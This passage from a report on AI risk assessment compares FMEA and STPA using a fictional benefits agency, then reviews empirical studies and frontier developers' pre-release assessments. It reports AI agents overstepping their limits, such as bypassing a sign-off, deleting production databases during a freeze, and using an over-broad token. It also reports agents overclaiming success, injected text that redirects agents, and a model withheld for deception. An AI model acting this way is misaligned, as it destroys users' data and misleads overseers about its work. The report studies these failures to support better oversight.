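Car makers now use a lookup table instead. According to the *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook* (2023), a guide from VDA QMC, the German car industry's quality body, an "action priority" now replaces the risk priority number. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), an FMEA standard, introduced the same approach. The team uses its three scores to find the priority in the table, which gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. If the priority is high, the team must recommend an action or document why the existing checks are acceptable, according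 to the software vendor Relyence's *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*.

The old number was also less dangerous, when used carefully, than its arithmetic suggests. Earlier practice already required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, regardless of that number (Quality Digest, 2020). An agency that followed this rule would have dealt with the false match despite its score of 90. Someone who later disputes a decision will care more about whether the table lists the false match than about its score.

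### STPA step by step

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, divide the method into four steps. Analysts begin with losses, which are outcomes that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. For the benefits agency, three obvious ones are:

- L1: a claimant loses their home or goes without essentials;
- L2: public money goes to people who are not entitled to it;
- L3: personal information reaches the wrong person.

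From these they derive hazards:

- H1: the agency withholds payment from an eligible claimant past the day rent is due (L1);
- H2: the agency keeps paying a claim that is not valid (L2);
- H3: a claimant's file contains another person's records (L1, L3).

A hazard has to be something the agency can control, such as when it pays, rather than how patient a landlord is. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to keep to about seven to ten hazards and to avoid the word "unsafe" in them, because "unsafe payment decision" doesn't specify what to prevent. Analysts then reverse the hazard to get a design rule, in this case that the agency must not withhold an eligible claimant's payment past rent day. They can add a fallback rule that if this does happen, the agency must notice and pay within a day.

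In the second step, they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. At the agency, managers set the flagging threshold and the number of caseworkers. The scoring system holds the payment for each flagged claim. A caseworker releases the payment or cancels the claim, and the payment system carries out these instructions. The information that comes back includes the documents claimants send to caseworkers and a weekly report to managers.

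Drawing the diagram can expose a problem immediately. For example, if the weekly report gives the number of flags but not how long claimants have been waiting, managers would decide how many caseworkers to employ without the figure that would show they have too few.

In the third step, the analysts take each instruction in the diagram and ask how it could cause a hazard in four ways. For the instruction "hold payment", the answers might be:

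| How the instruction goes wrong | Example at the agency | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The system does not hold payment on a claim from someone who has moved abroad | H2 |
| Given when it should not be | The system holds payment on a valid claim when rent is due | H1 |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | The system holds payment before asking the claimant for documents | H1 |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The hold stays on for weeks after the claimant has sent proof | H1 |

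Leveson and Thomas call these "unsafe control actions", and they want each entry to describe the real circumstances. "The system holds payment because it believes the claimant has a second job" would be a mistake at this stage, because the false belief is a cause and belongs in the next step. They also say the four categories are provably complete, but an analyst can still fail to think of an unsafe control action that belongs in one of them.

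The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could happen. The controller, whether a person or a program, might break down, follow a bad rule, receive a bad instruction from above, or have a wrong picture of the situation. Analysts also consider correct instructions that have no effect. For example, a caseworker might release a payment at 4 p.m., after the payment system closed its weekly run at noon, leaving the claimant to wait another week.

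In the scenario for a hold that lasts too long, half the caseworkers leave. The agency's system flags 2,780 claims, or about 53 a week if they arrive evenly over a year. Ten caseworkers who each clear six a week can keep up. If five leave, the others clear 30 a week, and the queue grows by about 23 a week. After 12 weeks, around 280 claimants are waiting, about 200 of them with valid claims, and the next person to join the queue will wait more than nine weeks. Nothing stops this, because the hold has no time limit and the managers' report leaves out waiting times.

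Newcomers tend to get stuck on this last step. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a more formal structure to guide them and to help reviewers find missing scenarios.

### What each method is good at

No part of the agency's system breaks in the queue scenario, and the remaining caseworkers review every file properly. Leveson and Thomas give a real example of this from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The ferries' movement triggered the devices, as designed, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

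A part can also be unreliable but do little harm, and the duplicate letter is a reasonable example. Slides from INCOSE, the professional society for systems engineers, distinguish scenarios that are "unsafe but not unreliable" from those that are "unreliable but not unsafe".

An FMEA team could also find the queue if it treated the caseworkers' review as a step and listed "the review is late" as a way that step could fail. But it might not ask why nobody would notice the delay, whereas an STPA team has to examine what information reaches the managers. When Rismani and colleagues analyzed the image software, they likewise found only through STPA that the team responsible for ethical standards might send its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them.

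FMEA finds the false match with less work than STPA. An engineer who knows that the software links records by name and birth date needs only a few minutes to ask what happens when two people share both. An STPA team would also find it, but only after agreeing on losses and hazards, drawing the diagram, listing the unsafe actions, and asking why the system might hold a valid payment.

It is harder to tell which method takes less time and money overall. In the image study, the lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis with either method. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods did and many more, with much less time and money. This strong claim deserves independent testing because Leveson and Thomas wrote the method's handbook.

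The agency could use both methods. It could apply FMEA to importing and matching records, where the steps are well defined and a failed step does obvious damage, and STPA to everything that happens after a flag.

### Where the first ideas come from

Both methods rely on the team to think of possible failures. A team that has never seen a wage record attached to the wrong person may omit that failure even if it follows the steps carefully. Analysts have several ways to avoid starting from nothing.

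One method is to use a published list. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks and sorts them by cause and by type of harm. Its categories include unequal performance across groups, which should prompt the agency to consider people with several employers, and overreliance, which should prompt it to consider staff who accept every flag.

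Such lists are better for spotting a missing topic than for writing an entry. "Unequal performance across groups" applies to almost any system, and the agency still has to work out which groups and why. A list also omits risks that are missing from its sources. Only 7% of the frameworks mention risks from several AI systems interacting, so an assessor who used just one framework would probably miss those risks.

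*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* describes preliminary hazard analysis, a quick first pass in which analysts use checklists and expert judgment before the design is settled. In its example, an AI system for allocating public services, the hazards include biased training data and a central store of personal data. These are as broad as the categories in the repository, so a team would need FMEA or STPA to derive specific failure modes from them. The paper also recommends updating risk models with evaluations, incidents and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

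Incident records show what has already gone wrong elsewhere. The two main public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, held 3,754 records between them in June 2026, including some duplicates. Both depend heavily on press reports, so they are likely to overrepresent dramatic failures of consumer products relative to routine administrative errors. A benefits agency would probably learn more from its own appeal files, where claimants have explained what the agency got wrong.

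Testers can look for failures that have not happened yet. For the scoring system, they might invent two claimants with the same name and birth date, or one with four part-time jobs, and see how it handles them. Others could play a dishonest claimant who tries to stay below the threshold.

Finally, analysts can ask the people the system will affect. Before their analysis, Rismani and colleagues held three workshops with 15 artists from six countries and interviewed eight people who had developed or evaluated image models. The artists talked about creativity, access to their craft and their reputations, and the researchers included these as losses in the STPA. An engineer working alone might have listed only image quality and speed.

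Consultation would help the agency most in estimating severity, which HMRC misjudged when it assessed its Child Benefit checks. But the artists in the image study only supplied material for the analysis and did not take part in it, so they could not challenge how the researchers used what they had said.

### AI agents, permissions and human oversight

So far, the agency's software only scores claims and places holds. An AI agent can carry out a task in several steps using other software, and how it fails depends on what its deployer allows it to do.

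Suppose the agency assigns an AI agent to tidy up finished reviews, and the agent reads "close the review" as "close the claim". The model and the mistake are the same in every row of this table, but an FMEA team might score the rows very differently.

| What the agent may do | What follows from the mistake | Severity | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read files and draft notes | A caseworker reads a wrong note | 2 | 3 |
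| Propose closing a claim, for a caseworker to approve | Payment stops if the caseworker approves without looking | 8 | 5 |
| Close claims itself | Payment stops and the claimant finds out on rent day | 8 | 9 |
| Close claims and delete their files | Payment stops and the agency cannot restore the evidence | 10 | 9 |

Wider permissions mainly make the mistake more severe, and removing the human check makes it harder to detect. An STPA team's diagram would show both effects, since each permission adds an instruction that the agent can give wrongly and each approval step adds a person who can stop a wrong instruction.

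*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 real incidents from the two public collections into 12 failure modes, according to what broke down between the agent and the people around it. It counts chatbots as agents with low autonomy.

| Stage | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| While the agent is working | People do not know they are dealing with an AI, or in what role; they cannot tell where information came from; they cannot see what the agent is doing; they cannot pause or limit it; it goes beyond what they asked |
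| When something goes wrong | Nobody notices the error; people notice but have no time to act; they try to stop the agent and fail; they cannot undo the damage |
| Over time | The agent's behaviour drifts; permissions spread beyond their original purpose; people come to depend on the agent |

All 12 failure modes occurred both when a person was involved at every step and when the agent worked mostly alone, but they took different forms. For example, a chatbot that oversteps may alter a photograph in a way nobody requested, whereas OpenAI's Operator agent bought a dozen eggs for about $31 after a journalist asked it to find cheap ones. If Operator had only been able to report back, the journalist would have received a list of shops instead.

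Many deployers rely on an approval step, and Wang and colleagues describe several ways it can fail. The agent may skip the step, or the step may not exist for the operation that matters. The person approving may stop reading what they approve. The agent may also inherit the authority of someone who is exempt from the check. In December 2025, Amazon's Kiro coding agent received a bug to fix and an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the two-person sign-off for changes to live systems. It deleted and rebuilt the environment, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours.

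Written instructions are weaker still. A company founder told Replit's coding agent to change nothing during a freeze, but it deleted his production database. At another company, PocketOS, an agent running in the coding tool Cursor used an access token meant for managing web domains. The token also allowed it to delete live data, and the agent erased the database and its backups in about nine seconds. A better-behaved model might not have done this, but a token without that permission would have prevented it with any model.

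The evidence is limited because Wang and colleagues compared different incidents, with different models and tasks, over a decade in which agents became far more capable. They did not run one model on one task under several sets of permissions, though they recommend doing so. Their counts come from press reports, so they do not measure how common each failure is. Their list of categories seems fairly complete for incidents of this sort. In a sample of 280 records that their search had passed over, they found 23 more incidents, and none needed a new category.

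The agent's surroundings matter too, and here there is a controlled experiment. Lia and Roy Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, gave 16 models the same personal tasks, such as changing the password of a payment app, with and without four everyday hazards:

- someone with no authority over the task asks for a change to it;
- a record contains text that tries to redirect the agent;
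- a message invites the agent to change something in an app that the task does not involve;
- an action returns an error that doesn't reveal whether it went through.

With all four present, the average success rate fell from 69.5% to 31.3%. Even Claude Fable 5.1, one of the strongest models, fell from 96.6% to 56.0%. The researchers planted the hazards in a simulated set of apps, so these figures don't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use. But they do show that a team can't fill in the occurrence column with an agent's score on clean tasks.

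The last hazard is especially relevant to a benefits agency. If an agent sends a payment, gets an ambiguous error and tries again without checking, the claimant may receive the money twice and later face a demand to repay it. An FMEA that covered only the model would probably miss this, because the problem starts with an error message from the payment system.

### What makes an entry useful later

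An entry in one of these tables may matter years later, when a claimant disputes a decision and a caseworker or tribunal tries to find out what happened. The entry will help them only if it describes when the failure occurs, what it looks like and who was supposed to deal with it. Four of the agency's entries could read as follows.

| Failure mode | Trigger | Observable sign | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
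| The system attaches another person's wages | Two people share a name and birth date, and the system checks no third identifier | Wages from an employer the claimant never named; a log entry showing a match on two fields | Head of data matching |
| A hold lasts too long | Flags arrive faster than caseworkers clear them | A hold older than 14 days | Head of operations |
| The agent pays twice | The payment system returns an error that leaves the outcome unclear | Two payments with the same claim number and amount | Payments manager |
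| Staff accept every flag | Heavy workload | A caseworker who upholds nearly all flags | Review team leader |

The trigger lets a caseworker rule a failure in or out. If the log shows that the system matched the claimant on three identifiers, a shared name and birth date cannot explain the error, and the caseworker should look for another cause. If the system matched on only two, a false match is a serious possibility, but someone still has to ask the claimant where they worked to check.

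The system has to be designed to produce the sign. A caseworker can check which fields the system matched only if the software records them, so the agency should write that requirement into its contract before it buys the system. Lia and Roy Dipta took this approach in their experiment, where a program can test for each failure mode using the agent's messages, the log of its actions and the final state of the databases. They had good reason not to rely on the agents' own accounts, because the share of runs in which an agent overclaimed success rose from 27.4% to 61.4% when all four hazards were present.

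For agents, the sign may also depend on details that people rarely write down. According to Wang and colleagues, neither public incident collection records how much autonomy an agent had, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether there was an approval step, or whether anyone could undo the result. The agency could log all of these for its own agent.

Naming an owner is the least technical part and probably the easiest to neglect. According to VDA QMC, the car industry's handbook requires teams to assign responsibilities and deadlines, document what they did, and confirm that it worked. If the agency's table had made the head of data matching responsible for adding the third identifier by a set date, a claimant could later ask whether that person had done it. If the table had assigned the job to "the project team", the claimant would have nobody to ask once the project had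 ended.

Some failures can be detected only across many decisions. A caseworker who accepts a flag without reading the evidence produces the same form as one who reads everything and agrees. But about 29% of the agency's flags are right, so if flags reach caseworkers at random, a careful caseworker would uphold ten in a row only about once in 250,000 times. The claimant sees just one of those ten decisions, so the agency has to look for the pattern itself.

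## Experiments and interviews on how well people identify failure modes

Leveson and Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook, report that their method finds more than older methods and takes much less time. An experiment with students in Germany supports the claim that it finds more, but not that it is faster.

### Three methods in the hands of students

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with FMEA and fault tree analysis. In fault tree analysis, an analyst starts from an accident and works backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it. The 21 participants, all students at the University of Stuttgart, analysed the software in a train's door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and a system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft.

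The students worked in three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, but on a different machine each time, so it could not reuse what it had learned about one machine. Before each task the students had two hours of training in the method, then two hours to list safety requirements for the software, for example that the train doors must not open between stations. At the end, each group merged its members' lists into one.

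| Average result | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (share of all requirements listed) | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Coverage (share of the types of requirement) | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Time in minutes | 88 | 94 | 116 |

Recall normally means the share of real problems found, but nobody knew how many problems these machines had. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner instead divided the number of requirements from each method by the number from all three. Their averages add up to exactly 1, so they seem to have counted a requirement again each time another group listed it, unless the lists never overlapped. A long list therefore scores well, and a danger that every group missed doesn't affect the result.

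Students listed about a third more requirements with STPA than with FMEA and took about a quarter more time, so they wrote down slightly more requirements per minute with STPA. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call STPA less efficient because they measure efficiency by time alone.

These differences are statistically significant, but each group handed in one merged list per task, so the comparison is based on nine lists rather than 21 people. A member of the researchers' research group was also developing software for STPA, although the students did not know what the experiment was testing.

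Experiments with students can show what beginners do with a method after a short course, and most people at a benefits agency's first risk workshop would also be beginners. A practised team might not need the extra 22 minutes that STPA took, but this experiment can't show whether that is so. Students also lack the knowledge of past failures that people gain at work, which would help them with any method.

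### Six analyses of one image generator

Rismani and colleagues gave the two methods far more time in their study of image software. The lead author spent at least 60 hours applying both methods to three stages: preparing the training data, placing the image model between a filter for prompts and a filter for finished pictures, and use by a film-maker who needs a storyboard for a client.

| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
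|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with its filters | 14 | 16 |
| Use by a film-maker | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The equal totals don't show that the methods are equally good, because a failure mode and an unsafe control action are different things and the researchers did not try to make every list complete. The contents of the lists are more informative. FMEA of the filters identified a concrete failure: a prompt filter may miss offensive Arabic words typed in Latin letters. STPA of the same stage found that the product team might never see what the picture filter blocks, and so might not learn that its settings were wrong. The fictional agency's managers have the same problem when their weekly report leaves out waiting times.

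One person did both analyses of each stage, so an idea from the first could easily turn up in the second. The Stuttgart experiment avoided this by changing the machine each time. Also, none of the authors had ten years' experience in safety engineering.

Rismani and colleagues checked their results against published research. Some of the failures were already known, and others, such as the filter that removes newly coined English words, were new as far as they knew. A match with the literature makes a predicted failure plausible, but a new one could be real or far-fetched. The researchers acknowledge that fuller validation is difficult because the failures they predicted had not happened.

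### Who should own the work

In the summer of 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people, from six companies, whose work involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and two were engineers.

The participants described no agreement on who is responsible for assessing a system. One product manager wondered whether the research team that made a test dataset or the managers of the products that use it should check that it is representative. Others pointed out that the people who assess a system often have no power to change it. Four of the six companies had formal ethics reviews, but a review is easy to avoid when it is optional and product teams get credit for launching products. One programme manager described colleagues who had to decide for themselves what was fair enough and worried about being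 liable if they were wrong.

When the interviewer introduced FMEA and STPA, most participants liked the structure of both. FMEA resembled exercises some already did. STPA appealed to them because it starts from the people who could lose something, but they thought it would need more training and more cooperation between teams. One research scientist had found it very difficult to get people to write down a model of an entire system, which STPA's second step requires. A product manager thought companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person" and change what they reward.

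The participants gave first impressions, and none was a safety engineer. They heard about each method for about five minutes, with a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it for ten. The interviews are good evidence of the obstacles to using either method at a technology company, but they can't show whether the participants would have found more failures by using one.

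In their image study, Rismani and colleagues suggest that the people who run a process should do the FMEA, since they know its steps, and that people who can see across several teams should do the STPA. They would start the STPA first because how teams and systems work together is harder to change than one component. At the benefits agency, the head of data matching could lead the FMEA of the matching step. The STPA would need somebody senior enough to ask why there are only ten caseworkers.

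### Language models as assistants

STPA can generate entries for 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios for a system with only five components and 20 instructions, according to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025). Language models can draft such entries in seconds, and researchers began testing them on this task soon after ChatGPT appeared.

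The results from 2023 are now mostly of historical interest. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) asked ChatGPT 78 questions about a water heater, such as whether opening a valve too early could make the water dangerously hot. They found something correct and useful in 64% of the answers, but only 35% of the words were correct and useful. As they added valves and a heat exchanger, the share of incorrect words rose from 11% to 36%. Checking a wrong answer sometimes gave them a new idea, a benefit their figures don't include.

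In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared the unsafe control actions ChatGPT identified with those in published expert analyses of a car's emergency braking system and an electricity management system. ChatGPT missed some of the experts' entries when asked for the whole analysis at once, but found all of them and added more when led through the method step by step. It did best when people checked and reworked each answer before asking the next question. The additions mean that the experts' published lists were incomplete, so a team that matches an expert list may still have missed many unsafe control actions.

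By 2025 the tools were better. Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed, a diagram of an aircraft's braking system and a list of losses and hazards. Reviewers who knew System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method, judged 39 of the 50 unsafe control actions GPT-4o generated (78%) and 49 of its 50 loss scenarios (98%) to be correct and useful.

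The second figure is too high. The list of hazards came from the STPA handbook and included some from its other examples, such as a satellite and a nuclear power plant. The model based 22 of its 50 scenarios on these hazards, and the reviewers accepted all 22. In one, a communication error stops a satellite from collecting scientific data. Raeisdanaei and colleagues argue that such entries can still be valid loss scenarios, but they are of no use to an engineer working on aircraft brakes. If these 22 are not counted as accepted, the share falls to 27 of 50, or 54%.

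A current model would probably not make this mistake. The reviewers' behaviour is the more lasting worry, because they acted like caseworkers who accept every flag. People also have less reason to check suggestions closely as they improve. The handbook's examples are public, so GPT-4o may have seen similar analyses in training. Analysing an agency's own payment rules and staffing would be a harder test for a model.

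A count of accepted suggestions leaves out the hazards that the model failed to suggest. Qi and colleagues found that a prompt written for STPA raised the share of correct answers by six percentage points over a general prompt, but the model correctly identified 1.5 fewer unsafe control actions per instruction analysed. An agency that chose its tool by acceptance rate would prefer the STPA prompt and get a shorter list of real dangers.

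### Whether people can use a finished assessment

An assessment must also be readable. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) designed a short visual summary of an AI system's purpose, data, benefits, risks and safeguards. They compared it with a conventional report of the same content in a study of 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public matched to the US population by age, sex and race.

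Each participant read a card about one invented system and a report about another. One system let supermarket customers pay by face recognition, and the other read number plates in the car park. After each document, the participant wrote an email for or against using the system. Two of the researchers then scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

| | Email score, report | Email score, card | Time, report | Time, card |
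|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

Overall, the emails scored 3.33 with the card and 2.12 with the report, and people with the card finished 17% to 25% sooner. Members of the public who had the card wrote better emails than compliance experts who had the report. This large effect matters for claimants because few of them will have a compliance expert to help them.

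Part of the effect may come from the scoring, which gave emails credit for covering risks and safeguards, since the card sets these out side by side. The participants were also doing a paid online task and had little reason to study a long report, whereas someone who might lose their home would probably read it more patiently.

The experiment tested whether readers could use risks that somebody had already found. Some participants suspected that the card left things out. This could be serious in a disputed decision, because a claimant needs the full entry for a failure such as the false match, and a card has little room for it. Bogucka and colleagues do not want cards to replace reports, and their design includes a code that links to the full document.

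### Whether two assessors would agree

Suppose a second team at the benefits agency scores the false match. The first team's scores of 9, 2 and 5 gave a risk priority number of 90. Scoring one point higher on each scale would double that number to 180, and scoring one point lower would reduce it to 32. Both teams could defend their scores, but one would rank the failure near the top of its list and the other near the bottom.

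Assessors would probably differ most on occurrence. A researcher whom Rismani and colleagues interviewed said that with some social risks you cannot tell whether the chance is 10% or 90%. The design of the assessment template also influenced how students saw risks and who they thought was responsible, according to work by Johnson and Heidari cited in *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024). The students played roles in an organisation and filled in different templates.

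The studies of language models and cards did measure agreement, but on easier questions. Diemert and Weber reported a kappa of 0.89 for their judgments of ChatGPT's answers. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The correction for chance can be large. If two assessors each call 90% of failures minor, they will agree about 82% of the time even if they choose which ones at random. An observed agreement of 85% would then give a kappa of only about 0.17.

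Diemert and Weber calculated their figure after they had discussed their judgments and changed some of them, so it is weak evidence of how much they agreed when working alone. In the card experiment, the two raters agreed on 85% of the emails before settling the rest with colleagues. Neither figure measures agreement on how severe or likely a failure was. Qi and colleagues warn that analysts' subjective opinions can make STPA results inconsistent.

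This matters if a claimant later relies on the assessment. She might argue that any competent team would have ranked the false match higher and fixed it, and the agency would reply that its score was reasonable. If the file holds only the agreed score, nobody can tell whether the agency's experts were unanimous or whether the caseworker on the team wanted a 6 for occurrence and lost the argument. The agency could easily avoid this by having each member score alone first and keeping those scores.

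### Counting the failures that everyone missed

These researchers counted the failures their participants listed, asked reviewers to judge them, or compared them with other people's lists. None of them tracked a system after deployment to see which failures the participants had missed.

Two independent lists of failure modes allow a rough estimate of how many are missing from both. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. Suppose one team finds 20 failure modes, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's failure modes, so it may have found half of all of them, which would make the total 30. Together the teams found 25, so about five are missing. The estimate assumes that what one team misses is unrelated to what the other misses. Teams that have read the same guidance tend to overlook the same things, so the number missing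 is probably higher.

A better test would compare the assessment with what happened later. Suppose the agency listed 40 failure modes before launch, and appeals and logs reveal ten different failures in the first year, six of them on the list. The assessors foresaw 60% of the failures that came to light. The other 34 entries are harder to judge, because somebody may have read the list and prevented those failures. Failures that no claimant noticed or appealed against would be missing from the count.

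To run this test, the agency has to keep the list as it stood on launch day. If staff add the false match to the same document after the first complaint, a later reader will think the staff had foreseen it.

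## Developers' reports on general-purpose AI models before release

The fictional agency's scoring system does one job, but the AI agent that tidies up the agency's finished reviews would more likely run on a general-purpose model, which can do many jobs, most of them chosen by other people after its release. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable of these models, also assess them before release, but they know nothing about the agency, its claimants or its caseworkers. Their reports describe what a model can do in general and concentrate on whether it could contribute to a catastrophe.

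### How a developer reaches a decision

OpenAI (2026) published a fairly full account of its process in May, to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and Europe. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers four categories of risk:

- cyber offence, meaning help with large and sophisticated cyberattacks;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, usually shortened to CBRN;
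- harmful manipulation, such as election interference;
- loss of control, meaning that people can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

Other developers use similar categories. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers the first three, adds the automation of machine-learning research, and takes an exploratory approach to misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use and loss of control, with separate assessments of CBRN, cybersecurity and manipulation.

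OpenAI first identifies scenarios in which a model could cause severe harm, then defines tiers of capability that would make those scenarios more likely. In the lowest cybersecurity tier, a model offers roughly what an attacker could find in public sources, or helps with known methods. In the middle tier, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. In the top tier, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help. Google builds its framework around similar thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels.

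Before release, OpenAI runs tests that stand in for these abilities, and it decides in advance which scores indicate that a model may have reached a new tier. A low score can help rule out a tier, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has reached it, so the company may bring in expert testers before it decides. When it can't rule out a tier, it has sometimes treated the model as having reached it. It also treats any measured ability as a minimum, because better tools or instructions may later improve the same model's performance.

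OpenAI then adds safeguards and judges the residual risk. If the risk is still too high, it does not deploy the model. If the risk is acceptable, it records why, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, makes recommendations, and the company's leaders make the final decision under the 2025 edition of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own rulebook for severe risks. The organisation that wants to sell the model therefore sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and accepts the risk, much as a provider does under Article 9 of the AI Act.

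Developers do not always have a finished test for each risk category they name. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may suit that risk better than testing before release. Most of its tiers for loss of control are also exploratory.

The harms covered in such a report may also be much larger than those at issue in an ordinary dispute. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. If each of the fictional agency's 1,980 wrongly flagged claimants lost $5,000, the total would be just under $10 million, or about 1% of the $1 billion threshold. A developer could therefore follow its framework perfectly without ever considering losses like these.

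### What developers must write down and keep

The European Union, California and New York have adopted rules for these assessments. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, lists the same four categories of risk as OpenAI does.

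Under that chapter, a developer normally sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on the market. The report must describe the risks, the tests and the safeguards, and justify accepting the remaining risk. It must also give the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail, which is presumably why OpenAI records them. The developer keeps its documentation for at least 10 years after the model goes on the market, and its records of serious incidents for at least five years.

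California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using models inside the company, normally every three months. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details from published documents, but must keep the full text for five years.

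New York's RAISE Act was stricter about records when the legislature passed it in June 2025. Developers would have had to keep their safety protocol, tests and results while the model was in use and for five years afterwards. The records of tests and results had to be detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law and may have loosened the retention rule. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

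| | What the developer writes | Who can see it | How long it must be kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, safety and security chapter (July 2025) | Risks, tests, safeguards and the reasons for accepting the remaining risk | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | At least 10 years after the model goes on the market; 5 years for incident records |
| California's SB 53 (September 2025) | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | The public, with redactions; the state also gets summaries on internal use | 5 years for the redacted material |
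| New York's RAISE Act (as passed in June 2025) | A safety protocol, and tests in repeatable detail | The public, with redactions; state officials can see the full protocol | As long as the model is in use, plus 5 years |

Europe's ten-year retention period is longer than most disputes over a benefit payment will last, so retention is unlikely to be a claimant's main problem there. Access is harder because the full report goes to a regulator. California's public reports are easier to get, but its five-year retention rule covers only the passages that a developer has redacted, so the raw test results may not survive. Most of the material kept under these rules concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so it would be of little use to a claimant whose file contains someone else's wages.

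### Outside testers and auditors

Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute also test frontier models, usually by agreement with the companies, as do private specialists. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate parts on independent external testing for CBRN, cybersecurity and manipulation. OpenAI counts outside evaluations among the evidence that can confirm or correct its own results.

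A tester learns about a model by trying to make it help with a cyberattack. An auditor could also check whether the company ran the tests it promised and whether anybody overruled the results.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. Their representatives met his AI task force on 3 December (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*), and Reuters reported the dates they agreed on. By 31 December, each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

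According to CFi.CN's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026), they should also publish a roadmap for safety controls in areas such as cybersecurity and biology by the end of the year, and set minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) also reports January dates for board reviews.

A Semafor report carried in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as "nonbinding", and Faisal adds that a company faces no penalty for missing a date. Each company also chooses and pays its own auditor. Companies have long hired their own financial auditors too, but settled standards and legal liability back financial audits. The AI audits' usefulness to outsiders will depend on what the auditors can see and how much of it they can publish.

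### Two releases in autumn 2026

OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not do so because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, who leads safety work at the company, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what people intend. According to Reuters, The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had shown more deception and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

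This is good evidence that an assessment can stop a release, because OpenAI gave up a planned product in a competitive market without a regulator requiring it. It is weaker evidence that assessments will usually do so. The delay was short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI also set its own standard for release, and a company under more commercial pressure could set a lower one.

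A shelved model may also leave less of a public record than a released one. California's law requires a report when a developer deploys a new model, so a model shelved after failing its assessment may never have one. Without that report, other developers may miss a lot they could have learned from the tests it failed.

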